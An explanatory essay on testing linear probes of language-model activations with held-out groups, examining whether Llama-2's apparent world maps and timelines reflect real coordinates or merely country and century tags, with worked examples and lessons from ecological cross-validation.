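# Testing probes on held-out groups, and what the results show about a language model

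## What a probe is and why its accuracy is hard to interpret

A probe is a small predictive model that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to find out what information that activity carries. They run text through the network, which stays unchanged, and record the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They then train the probe to predict some property of the text from those numbers, such as a word's part of speech, a review's sentiment, or a city's latitude. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to work on word vectors in 2015. The name comes from Alain and Bengio, who used simple classifiers to compare the layers of a network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) singles out their work as an early and influential example of probing.

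Researchers usually score a probe on items held out at random. In a harder test, the block holdout, they hold out an entire group, such as every place in France or everyone who died in one century, and score the probe on that group. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) brought this test into the debate over whether language models contain maps of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark probed two families of models, Meta's Llama-2 and EleutherAI's Pythia, which are now old and a poor guide to current models' geographic knowledge. Researchers still use probes, and a good score is still hard to interpret. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses layer-by-layer probes to study fine-tuned versions of GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

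### From a name to a row of numbers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next (leaving out some rescaling) as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

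where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time, transforms what is already there and often supplies stored facts. Because each layer adds to what it receives, the vector at layer 20 equals the token's starting vector plus everything that twenty layers have contributed. An activation, in the sense that matters here, is this vector at one layer and one token. It has 4,096 entries in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest, and none of them comes labelled "latitude".

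To collect activations for a list of names, Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model and saved the vector at the name's last token, at every layer. The models process text from left to right, so the vector at "Los" cannot reflect "Angeles", and attention can draw on the whole name only at the last token. Barenholtz (2026) reports in *World Properties without World Models* that Pythia splits 97% of the place and person names into more than one token, with a median of three. The procedure produces one table per layer, with a row for each name and a column for each entry of the vector.

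The surrounding text affects these numbers, though less than one might expect. When Gurnee and Tegmark put an explicit question about latitude and longitude before the name, the probes did hardly any better. Putting ten random tokens before the name made them clearly worse, and writing the name in capitals also made them somewhat worse. For newspaper headlines, adding a full stop and using the activation at that token improved the score, perhaps because the model summarizes a sentence at its closing punctuation. A probe's score is therefore specific to the combination of model, layer, token position and prompt.

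### Fitting a linear probe

The probe itself is about as simple as a predictor can be. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the products. For places it needs two sets of weights, one for latitude and one for longitude. Write $A$ for the table of activations, $Y$ for the true values and $W$ for the weights. Ridge regression, the method Gurnee and Tegmark used, chooses

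$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - AW\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

and predicts $\hat Y = A\hat W$. The first term in the minimisation adds up the squared errors on the training names. The second is the penalty, which makes large weights expensive.

Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$) this is ordinary least squares, which, with thousands of weights to set, will fit chance patterns in the training names. The penalty changes the solution little along directions in which the activations vary strongly, but shrinks it almost to zero along directions in which they barely vary, where a good fit takes very large weights. If $s$ is the singular value of $A$ for a direction, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient there by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, which is 0.9 when $s^2$ is nine times $\lambda$ and 0.1 when it is a ninth of $\lambda$.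 Gurnee and Tegmark set $\lambda$ by cross-validation within the training data, leaving out one name at a time and checking how well a probe fitted to the remaining names does on it.

The probe is kept weak because a more powerful one could do much of the computing itself, and its success would then reveal less about the network. Gurnee and Tegmark tried a nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units, and it gained little. On the largest Llama-2 model, it raised the score for world places from 0.911 to 0.926 and lowered the score for New York from 0.359 to 0.312. A weighted sum of the activations therefore gets nearly all the information about place and time that the bigger probe could. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* points out that a linear probe can fail on structure that a nonlinear one recovers, so a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is missing.

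### Scores on randomly chosen names

Those scores are values of R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for item $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar y$ is the mean of the true values in the test set. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the mean every time scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0. Barenholtz found scores as low as −0.94 when the test places came from a continent that was not in the training data.

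Errors can be large even when R² is high. At an R² of 0.911, the typical (root-mean-square) error is still about 30% of the target's standard deviation. Barenholtz, who repeated the experiment on the smallest Llama-2 model and came within 0.01 of the published scores, also reports errors in kilometres and years. On a subset of places where R² was about 0.9, the median error was 760 km, which is more than the distance from Paris to Marseille. For historical figures, with an R² of 0.78, the median error was 95 years in a range of nearly 2,800.

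To avoid an inflated score, researchers fit the probe on one part of the data and compute R² on the rest. In a random split, each item is assigned to a part by chance. Gurnee and Tegmark's default split is mostly random, but they kept together all New York locations in one complex, such as a university or an airport, and all works by one creator. The table gives their results for the largest Llama-2 model, with 70 billion parameters, at a layer 60% of the way through the model.

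| Dataset | Names | Property predicted | Examples | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | Los Angeles; St. Peter's Basilica; Caspian Sea | 0.911 |
| United States places | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | Fenway Park; Columbia University; Riverside County | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | Borden Avenue Bridge; Trump International Hotel | 0.359 |
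| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | Cleopatra; Dante Alighieri; Carl Sagan | 0.835 |
| Entertainment | 31,321 | release date | Stephen King's It; Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | publication date | "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj" | 0.746 |

The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the songs, films and books date from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines appeared in the *New York Times* from 2010 to 2020. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Bigger models did better, especially on the New York dataset, where R² rose from 0.219 at 7 billion parameters to 0.359 at 70 billion. Low scores were expected there, since most of the entries are obscure schools, churches and housing blocks. Llama-2 also beat Pythia by a wide margin, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to its much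 larger training corpus (2 trillion tokens against 300 billion).

### Did the model hold the map, or did the probe draw it?

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn only a vast collection of superficial statistics or something more coherent, and they interpreted their results as evidence of coherence. But they fit the probe using the true coordinates of tens of thousands of places, so the shape of the resulting world map could come from Llama-2's activations or from those coordinates.

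Under a random split, if Lyon is in the test set, the training set will contain many other French places and their coordinates. Lyon's activation almost certainly carries some mark of being in France. The probe can learn to associate that mark with France's average position and so put Lyon in the right part of Europe, even if nothing in the model relates France to Spain or Germany (Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility themselves). By Barenholtz's calculation, 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% of the variance in longitude in the world dataset lies between countries, so a predictor that used only each place's country would score above 0.911.

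Some names contain the cue themselves. About a quarter of the names in the world places dataset originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that they would not take activations from the name of a state. This is a reasonable precaution, but attention can still carry information from "Iowa" forward to the last token.

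Random splits cause the same problem outside geography. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, calls it group leakage and gives the example of eye scans split by eye, where one patient's left eye can be in the training set and the right eye in the test set. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured the effect on methods for detecting language models' false answers, using a dataset with several questions about each scientist. The measure was AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A neural-network probe on a Llama model scored 0.904 when questions were split at random and 0.765 when all questions about a person were kept in the same set. Another detector's score fell only from 0.917 to 0.908. On a Mistral model, the random split even ranked the two detectors in the wrong order. The neural-network probe scored 0.867 against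 the other detector's 0.846 with the random split, but 0.681 against 0.824 with the split by person.

A random split still detects a probe that has merely memorised its training names, and it correctly estimates how well the probe would do on more places from the same countries. That is enough for someone who only wants to locate such places. A claim about the model is harder to support, because every test item comes from a country whose position the probe has already learned from the labels. The probe could therefore score well whether the model has a real map or only country tags.

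### Decodable, represented, used

Much of the confusion over probes comes from conflating three claims: that a property can be decoded from the activations, that the model represents it, and that the model uses it. A high score on a random split is good evidence for the first claim, which requires only that the activations carry information about the property. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives everyday examples of carrying information: smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer about temperature. This is a weak requirement, since even the word "Lyon" carries information about a latitude for anyone with an atlas. A successful linear probe shows, more specifically, that a weighted sum of the activation's entries is enough to recover the latitude.

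If a model represents latitude, its activations already hold places in some geographic arrangement, which the probe reads instead of constructing. A probe can be accurate without such a representation, as an example in *Beyond Decodability* (2026) shows. A probe may predict a word's grammatical category with high accuracy only because the activation identifies the word and particular words tend to belong to particular categories. The activation may then hold no information about grammar itself. Similarly, a probe could predict a place's latitude only because the activation identifies its country, and places in the same country tend to have similar latitudes. Tracing a geographic arrangement to word statistics would not show that it is absent from the activations, since Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*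 that regularities in which words occur together can themselves produce smooth geometric structure.

Philosophers sometimes set stricter criteria for saying that a system represents a property. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) reports that Harding's criteria require the activations to carry information about the property, the system to use that information, and the activations to be capable of misrepresenting the property. The presence of information and its use should still be considered separately, because the evidence for each is so different. Testing a probe on held-out groups provides evidence about how the activations are arranged, but it cannot show that any later computation depends on that arrangement. Barez and colleagues note that an activation may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

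To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Results have been mixed. Belinkov describes two such experiments. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust activations, which improved a model's handling of subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues found that removing an easily decoded property did not necessarily do much harm to the model's word predictions. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) found a gap between what linear probes could decode about geometric constraints in design sketches and the choices the same models made about those constraints.

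Gurnee and Tegmark state that decodability does not imply use, and they ran some interventions. They looked for single neurons whose weights resembled the probe's directions, and in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 they found one whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Setting its activity to different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. That is decent evidence that the model uses something to do with time. The evidence for space is harder to interpret. When they switched off one "space neuron", the correct next word was "Europe" in five of the ten predictions that worsened most. One would expect this result equally from a neuron that tracks a coordinate and from one that only registers which continent a place is on.

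## How a probe can draw a map that the model does not have

Gurnee and Tegmark explain how a probe could produce a map from features that only record which country a place is in. They expect Llama-2 to have one such binary feature for each country. The feature for France, for example, would be a direction in activation space along which French places score 1 and all other places score 0. Suppose these directions are nearly orthogonal (at right angles), so that a high score on one implies nothing about the others. Then anyone with an atlas can construct a good latitude probe without training anything, by multiplying each country's direction by that country's latitude and adding up the results.

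In symbols, let $d_c$ be the direction for country $c$, with length 1, and let $\bar y_c$ be the country's mean latitude. The activation $a_i$ of place $i$ consists of its own country's direction $d_{c(i)}$ plus other material, which for simplicity is orthogonal to all the country directions. Then

$$w = \sum_c \bar y_c\, d_c \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad w\cdot a_i \approx \bar y_{c(i)}$$

because $d_c \cdot d_{c'}$ is 1 when the two countries are the same and about 0 otherwise. The probe puts Lyon and Lille at the same point, the centre of France, and does the same for every other country. The resulting world map looks respectable. Yet in these activations France is exactly as far from Spain as it is from Japan, since any two orthogonal directions of length 1 are the same distance apart. The arrangement of the countries comes entirely from the numbers $\bar y_c$, and ridge regression can work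 those out from the training labels.

The country directions do not have to be orthogonal. As long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others, some set of weights will reproduce any list of country latitudes. Barenholtz's test places have 273 country labels, and an activation with 4,096 entries has ample room for 273 such directions. Readable features need not be orthogonal either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a linear probe can read two features even when they have almost the same direction. They have to be roughly orthogonal only if the vectors that represent them and the vectors that read them out all have lengths near 1.

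The labels used to train a probe help determine the shape of the map it produces. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024), a LessWrong post, describes a small experiment that repeated the map test on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on latitude and longitude produced a flat map. A probe trained on three-dimensional coordinates, using the same activations, produced a globe, with an average straight-line error through the Earth of 535 miles. jacob_drori concludes that language models contain a pretty good linear representation of a globe. But country tags would yield a globe as easily as a flat map, since the probe only has to attach three numbers to each country instead of two. If the activations encoded location only as one latitude direction and one longitude direction, no weighted sum of the two could bend the flat map into a sphere. Getting both shapes therefore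 suggests a larger set of features, each covering part of the world, although it does not show whether those parts are countries. The experiment also favoured country tags, because it included only places whose country the model could name correctly.

### An invented world with four countries

The following example is an illustration, with made-up countries and made-up activations. Four countries of equal size have mean latitudes of 10, 20, 50 and 60 degrees. In each of them half the places lie 2 degrees north of the mean and half lie 2 degrees south. The overall mean is 35, so the variance between countries and the variance within them are

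$$\frac{(-25)^2+(-15)^2+15^2+25^2}{4}=425 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^2=4$$

The two add up to a total variance of 429. Suppose the activations contain membership features and nothing else. Under a random split with plenty of places, the probe learns each country's mean and predicts it for every test place there. It gets the 425 right and misses the 4, so

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{4}{429}=\frac{425}{429}=0.99$$

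The probe would get the same score if the latitudes were wrong. If the four countries were given latitudes of 50, 10, 60 and 20, in that order, the membership features would still give 0.99, because the probe would learn to match each country's feature to its new latitude. But the probe would score 0 on these new latitudes if the model's only geographic feature were a single coordinate that rose in step with the original ones.

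We now withhold the country at 60 and train the probe on the other three. The probe has an intercept, a constant added to every prediction, and the ridge penalty does not apply to it. The penalty on the other weights is vanishingly small, so the probe fits the training countries as closely as it can. If several sets of weights fit equally well, training selects the one with the smallest sum of squares.

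**Membership features alone.** Write $b$ for the intercept. To fit the training countries, their membership features need weights of $10-b$, $20-b$ and $50-b$. Any $b$ would do, so the penalty decides, and it picks the $b$ that minimises

$$(10-b)^2+(20-b)^2+(50-b)^2$$

The probe predicts a latitude of 26.7 for the withheld country, which is actually at 60. That country's membership feature was 0 for every training place, so it gets no weight, and the prediction is just the intercept, which is the mean of the three training latitudes ($80/3 = 26.7$). The feature identifies places in the same country without encoding where that country is.

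**Membership features plus one "northern" feature.** Add a feature that is 1 for places in the countries at 50 and 60 and 0 elsewhere. For the training country at 50, the probe now has two features with which to cover the gap of $50-b$. Splitting the gap evenly is cheapest, so the penalty minimises

$$(10-b)^2+(20-b)^2+2\left(\frac{50-b}{2}\right)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $2.5\,b = 55$, so $b=22$. The remaining 28 degrees divide into 14 for the country's own feature and 14 for the northern one. A place in the withheld country has the northern feature, so the probe predicts $22+14=36$ degrees.

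**An ordered but compressed coordinate.** Replace all of these features with a single number that takes the values 0, 1, 3 and 3.2 in the four countries. The order is right, but the two northernmost countries are squeezed together. The probe fits a straight line through the training points (0, 10), (1, 20) and (3, 50). Least squares gives a slope of $95/7 = 13.57$ and an intercept of $60/7 = 8.57$, so at 3.2 the prediction is

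$$\frac{60}{7}+\frac{95}{7}\times 3.2=\frac{364}{7}=52$$

If the coordinates are instead 1, 2, 5 and 6, the training points lie exactly on a line where latitude is ten times the coordinate, so the probe predicts a latitude of 60 at coordinate 6.

The same arithmetic gives a prediction for each of the other countries when it is the one withheld.

| What the activations hold | R², random split | Country at 10, withheld | Country at 20, withheld | Country at 50, withheld | Country at 60, withheld |
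|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership features | 0.99 | 43.3 | 40 | 30 | 26.7 |
| Membership and "northern" features | 0.99 | 34 | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| Compressed coordinate | 0.97 | 2.8 | 24.4 | 55.7 | 52 |
| Linear coordinate | 0.99 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 60 |

The random split hardly distinguishes the four cases. If anything, it ranks them wrongly, since the compressed coordinate scores lowest even though it holds the countries in their true order. Withholding a country separates the cases by tens of degrees.

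With membership features alone, the probe reverses the north-south order of the withheld countries, placing the northernmost one furthest south. This happens because the probe can only predict the mean position of the countries it was trained on, and withholding a northern country moves that mean south. With dozens of countries, withholding one would barely move the mean, so the probe would place every withheld country near the middle of the map.

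The "northern" row shows that a coarse feature shared by several countries is enough for partial success on a holdout. The activations contain no ordering of countries beyond a single yes-or-no fact. Even so, the probe places both northern countries north of both southern ones, and its predictions across the four countries correlate with the truth at 0.63. That would look like decent generalisation, though within each pair the predictions are still backwards. Gurnee and Tegmark similarly concede that their own results could reflect a hierarchy of such features that cuts across country borders.

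### Overlapping tags and faint coordinates

This can happen even if the model has no separate "northern" feature. Suppose the model has only membership features, and the direction for the country at 60 overlaps with the direction for the country at 50, with a cosine of 0.4. The probe trained without the country at 60 has an intercept of 26.7 and a weight of 23.3 on the feature for the country at 50. A place in the withheld country activates that feature at 0.4 of full strength, so the probe predicts $26.7 + 0.4\times 23.3 = 36$, the same as before.

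There is some reason to expect overlaps of this kind. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. The input was a list of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. A network is usually expected to keep the directions of rare, unrelated features as far apart as it can, because overlap causes interference. Prieto and colleagues found that words which tend to appear together got overlapping directions when the layer was narrow or when training penalised large weights. The overlap was useful because the presence of "December" helped the network to reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle. The autoencoder is far simpler than Llama-2, but country names have the same sort of statistics.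 If Norway and Sweden turn up in the same articles, their tags may well overlap, and a probe trained without any Norwegian places could use that overlap to put Norway near Sweden.

Whether to call this a map is partly a matter of taste. If country tags overlap more the closer the countries are, they contain geographic information, and with enough graded overlaps one could reconstruct a fair map from them. A few broad clusters contain much less geographic information. The holdout prediction of 36 is compatible with either graded overlaps or broad clusters.

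Conversely, a probe can do badly on a withheld country even when the activations contain a coordinate. The last two rows of the table assume that the coordinate is the only thing in the activations, but a real model would presumably have country tags as well. The probe can then fit the training latitudes with either, and the penalty favors the combination with the smallest weights. When country tags are added to the linear coordinate (1, 2, 5, 6), the prediction for the withheld country at latitude 60 drops from 60 to 56.6. With the compressed coordinate, it drops from 52 to 47.5. If the linear coordinate is ten times fainter, with values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, using it requires a weight ten times as large, so the probe mostly uses the tags and predicts 29.3. This is scarcely better than it would do with no coordinate at all, although the activations contain a perfect one.

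A poor holdout result can mean that the coordinate was missing, or that it was there but the probe could fit the training labels more easily with the tags. Places within a training country could help the probe learn to use the coordinate, if the coordinate also tracks their positions, because the tags cannot account for differences within a country. But in the example the coordinate is constant within each country, and the real dataset has very little within-country variation to learn from.

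### How far group labels go in the real data

The invented world has 99% of its variance between countries, which might look rigged. The real datasets are nearly as bad. Nearly all the variance in the coordinates of world places lies between countries, as mentioned earlier, and Barenholtz found that 99.6% of the variance in historical figures' death years lies between centuries. The statistic is the same one as $425/429$ above:

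$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variance of the group means}}{\text{total variance}}$$

with each group counted in proportion to its size.

To turn these shares into a benchmark for probes, Barenholtz used a group-mean oracle. The oracle is told each test item's true group and predicts the average of that group in the training data. It never sees an activation. On the original random split it does better than the probes on every target:

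| Target | Variance between groups | R² of the group-mean oracle | R² of a probe on Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude (groups: countries) | 96% | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Longitude (groups: countries) | 97% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Year of death (groups: centuries) | 99.6% | 1.00 | 0.78 |

A score above the oracle's would show that a probe had picked up something about positions inside groups. All the scores for world places and historical figures, including those for the 70-billion-parameter model, are below the oracle's, so they don't show whether the probes picked up anything of this kind.

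The probe does not need a tag for every place. Suppose that Llama-2-7B's activations identified the country for 92% of places and that the probe predicted the overall mean for the rest. If the unidentified places were scattered like the others, R² for latitude would be about $0.92\times 0.96=0.88$, which is the observed score. The 92% figure may be a little high. In jacob_drori's check, the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct named the right country for only about 82% of the places, which would give an R² of 0.79 by the same arithmetic. But a model that cannot name a place's country may still encode its region, and a question-and-answer test does not measure quite the same thing as an activation. The comparison is too rough to rule out a probe that relies on tags, but it suggests that some of those tags would have to be regional.

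The oracle's perfect score on death years deserves less weight than its scores on places, because a century is just the death year rounded, whereas a country is a separate fact about a place. Death years spread evenly over a century have a variance of $100^2/12$, or about 833, which is a standard deviation of 29 years. The dataset spans nearly 3,000 years and has a total variance of more than 200,000, so knowing the century leaves only about 0.4% unexplained. Barenholtz also used a coarser and more informative grouping, dividing the figures into three eras: before AD 500, from 500 to 1400, and after 1400. The era alone accounts for 80% of the variance. An R² of 0.78 therefore doesn't require a detailed timeline, since a predictor with only three possible answers could do slightly better.

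This arithmetic does not necessarily apply to the other datasets. Country tags cannot distinguish places within the United States, so a probe would need tags for states or smaller areas. Barenholtz did not analyse that dataset or the one for New York City. New York's five boroughs are large compared with the city, so borough tags presumably leave much more of the variance unexplained.

To remove the tags from the activations, Barenholtz fitted a linear map from each item's country or century to its activation and subtracted the predicted part. This removed a fifth to a quarter of the activations' variance for places and less than 4% for historical figures. He then trained new probes on the remainder, and R² fell to 0.01 or less on every target.

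This outcome was close to inevitable, whether or not the model has a genuine latitude coordinate. After the subtraction, every country has nearly the same average activation, so a linear probe can predict only the roughly 4% of variance that lies within countries. The subtraction removes the country averages of a genuine coordinate as well as those of a set of tags, because both can be predicted from the country. In the invented world, where every feature is constant within a country, it would bring all four rows of the table to zero, including the one with the perfect coordinate.

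## Running the test, from the split to the score

Withholding a country from the probe's training distinguishes a coordinate from a set of country tags better than subtracting country averages does, because the probe is not trained on the labels it would need to attach a latitude to that country's tag. If the country is France, the researcher withholds only the coordinates of French places, fits the probe to places in the rest of the world, and checks where it puts the French ones. Llama-2 was still trained on plenty of text about France.

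In outline, the procedure is:

```
name the suspected cue; choose groups that carry it (e.g. countries)
fix the layer L without looking at any held-out score

for each group g:
    test  = items in g
    train = items outside g, minus close relatives of the test items
    fit any centring, scaling or dimension reduction on train
    choose the penalty by leaving out whole groups within train
    fit the probe on train at layer L; store its predictions for test
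    do the same with group labels in place of activations

score the stored predictions, for the probe and for the labels
repeat with random folds, and score the same items again
resample whole groups to get intervals
```

Each pass through the loop fits a new probe, and ridge regression needs little enough compute to make fitting a few hundred of them practical. A map of the held-out predictions therefore combines results from different probes. Each probe predicts the position of one country after being fitted to the positions of all the others.

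### Choosing what to withhold

The held-out block should be chosen so that the probe can't rely on the suspected cue. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that a probe could be relying on tags for countries, so they withheld one country at a time from the world dataset. For the other datasets they withheld a state, a New York borough, a century of deaths, a decade of songs, films and books, or a year of headlines.

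Withholding France still leaves Belgium, Spain and Germany in the training set, along with any features they share with France. If Llama-2 has a feature for western Europe or for French-speaking places, the probe can use it to put France in roughly the right location. Withholding all of Europe removes most of this help. Barenholtz did this with five continents, the smallest with 2,406 places (Africa) and the largest with 9,953 (the Americas).

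Withholding a continent makes the task harder in other ways too. Leaving out the Americas removes three in ten of the places used to fit the probe and almost every longitude west of the Azores. The probe must then predict longitudes far outside the range it was fitted to. If it fails, the activations may hold no map, or one whose scale differs across the Atlantic. Withholding a single country rarely requires much extrapolation, so a failure is stronger evidence against a map, but a success is less impressive.

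A compromise is to leave both France and its neighbours out of the training set and score the probe only on places in France. Running the test at several block sizes also shows how quickly the score falls as the blocks grow.

When holding out a time period, the tester can likewise choose one from the middle or from either end. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five blocks of about 7,000 people each. When he withheld those who died between 1386 and 1599, the probe had to interpolate, because it was trained on people who died before and after those years. When he withheld those who died after 1814, it had to extrapolate beyond the dates in its training data.

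A bent or compressed timeline does less harm to interpolation, because a line fitted on both sides of a gap cannot go very far wrong inside it. But a probe that has only tags can also do well at interpolation. Suppose five equal periods have mean dates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If we withhold the period at 3, a tag-based probe predicts the mean of the other four, which is exactly 3. If we withhold the period at 5, it predicts 2.5 and misses by more than half the range of dates it was trained on. A good result on a middle period can therefore come from the period's position alone. Testing on an end period rules this out, but it also requires the timeline to continue in a straight line, so it makes sense to report the two kinds of result separately.

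Withholding a type of entity tests a different possibility, that Llama-2 has one latitude direction for cities and another for lakes and mountains, which a probe could add up. Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one type at a time, except for the types that made up most of a dataset (populated places and songs). A probe that relies on country tags can pass this test easily. If French cities and French lakes share a tag, training on the cities is enough to put the lakes in France. Success across types is therefore evidence that the types share features, which may or may not form a map.

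Some items are so closely related that they should always stay on the same side of the split. The entertainment dataset gives each title with its creator, as in "Stephen King's It", so a probe trained on King's other books could predict the date from his name. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore made exceptions in their default split to keep each creator's works on the same side, and did the same for buildings in the same complex.

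Withholding a decade does not stop the same creator from appearing in both the training and test sets. A probe trained on King's novels from the 1970s and 1990s could use his name to place his 1980s novels in between. Preventing this would require dropping every creator with a work in the withheld decade from the training set. That would remove a good deal of data from the neighbouring decades, so it is probably best as an additional check.

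### What ecologists learned from withholding regions

Ecologists have argued over these choices for years. They measure something, such as forest biomass, at a limited number of sites and train a model to predict it elsewhere from climate and satellite data. They usually score the model by cross-validation, which means dividing the sites into several parts, or folds, and using each in turn as the test set.

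Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, explain why random folds overstate such a model's accuracy. In one of their examples, a lizard has spread gradually through a chain of islands, so neighbouring islands have similar populations. They also have similar climates, so the model would use climate as a stand-in for location even if climate made no difference to the lizard. The model would score well on random folds, because most test islands have neighbours in the training set. A country tag can stand in for latitude in the same way.

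A blocked split nearly always gives a worse score than a random one, but the worse score isn't necessarily more accurate. Roberts and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on 100 simulated landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells. They trained a model on one landscape and took its average error on the other 99 as its true error. Random folds underestimated that error. Spatial blocks gave much closer estimates if they were substantially larger than the distance over which the model's errors were correlated (about 10 cells).

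They also used satellite tracking data from 43 female elk in Alberta. With random folds, every elk contributed positions to both training and test sets, and the model looked outstanding. Withholding whole animals lowered the scores and made them vary much more between folds. The scores did not fall further when the withheld animals also had home ranges that did not overlap with those in the training set. Roberts and colleagues concluded that the individual animal was a large enough block.

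The same comparison would be useful for probes. If dropping France's neighbours from the training set does no extra harm to the predictions for France, the probe was not relying on features that only the neighbours share with France.

The choice of split can change what we conclude about a model. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) predicted forest biomass in central Africa in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) report in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* that the model's R² varied between 0.14 and 0.53 depending on how it was evaluated.

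Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, object that testing on held-out spatial blocks can greatly overestimate a map's error. They took an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth and drew 500 samples of 500 cells under each of three sampling designs. This let them compare each method's estimated error with the actual error over the whole map. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the sampled cells were spread across the area, but underestimated the error when they were clustered. The two spatial methods overestimated the error under all three designs.

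They attribute this to a conflict between two aims of spatial methods. The test sites should be far from the training sites, but the model should not have to extrapolate to conditions absent from its training data. Because distant places tend to have different conditions, Wadoux and colleagues see no proper way to achieve both. They recommend collecting a fresh random sample of the area instead.

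Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated this simulation with more sampling designs. They argue that a split should be about as difficult as the predictions the model will have to make. Random folds suit predictions within a well-sampled area and blocked folds suit predictions in a new region, but most real cases fall in between. When the whole prediction area lay outside the sampled region, even blocked folds overestimated the model's accuracy.

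This dispute is about the accuracy of maps, whereas someone who probes Llama-2 wants to know which features the prediction depends on. Linnenbrink and colleagues set such explanatory work aside and say that it probably needs splits that enforce extrapolation. Roberts and colleagues likewise call for blocks when the goal is to identify causal predictors. The objection therefore doesn't justify going back to random splits.

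A probe can do badly on a withheld continent because extrapolation is hard, even if the activations contain a good map, so a low score doesn't show that the map is missing. In their simulation, Roberts and colleagues could reduce this problem by scoring only test sites whose conditions resembled those in the training set. There is no equally clean remedy for probes. If Llama-2 has a tag for each country, every activation from a withheld country contains a direction absent from the training activations, so the test data will always differ somewhat from the training data.

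### Keeping the withheld block out of every choice

Information can leak from a withheld block even if none of its items enter the final fit. The most tempting mistake is to score every layer on the withheld countries and report the best one, which uses the withheld labels to choose the layer. If ten layers were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the highest score would be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation is smaller, but the bias is always upward.

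For the random split, Barenholtz set aside a fifth of the training names as a validation set and chose the layer that scored best on it, which for places was layer 24 of Llama-2-7B. He could not reuse that layer for the continent holdouts because the training names came from every continent, so he had chosen it partly for its performance on the continent he was about to withhold. Instead he fixed layer 19 in advance, because it is about 60% of the way through the model, the depth Gurnee and Tegmark had used.

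A layer fixed in advance may not be the best one for generalising to new groups. The alternative is to choose the layer separately in each fold, by holding out some of the training groups and comparing layers on them. This works well with hundreds of countries, though it takes more computation. If the groups are five continents, each fold has only four left for choosing the layer, and the choice may vary from fold to fold. I would trust a conclusion more if it held over a broad range of layers, which is easy to check by plotting the held-out score at every layer.

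The penalty must be tuned with the same care. Barenholtz, like Gurnee and Tegmark, tuned it by leaving out one training name at a time. This leaks nothing from the withheld block, but it tunes the penalty for the wrong task. When Madrid is left out, other Spanish places remain in the training set, so the procedure selects the penalty that works best on countries the probe has already trained on.

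A simulation by Roberts and colleagues suggests that this can matter. They generated data for 50 species whose body mass depended on latitude through a simple curve, with related species deviating from the curve in similar ways. Random cross-validation and plain leave-one-out were among the worst methods for recovering the form of the curve. The worst methods succeeded in only 12–18% of runs and tended to choose a form that was too complicated. Withholding groups of related species worked considerably better. By analogy, tuning the penalty by leaving out one name at a time may let the probe rely too heavily on tags, so that its score understates what the activations could support. Leaving out whole countries during tuning would avoid this.

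Centring, scaling and principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) should also be computed from the training items alone. These steps use no labels, so a mistake here does less damage. But if activations from the withheld country help determine which directions are kept, that country is no longer unseen data for the probe.

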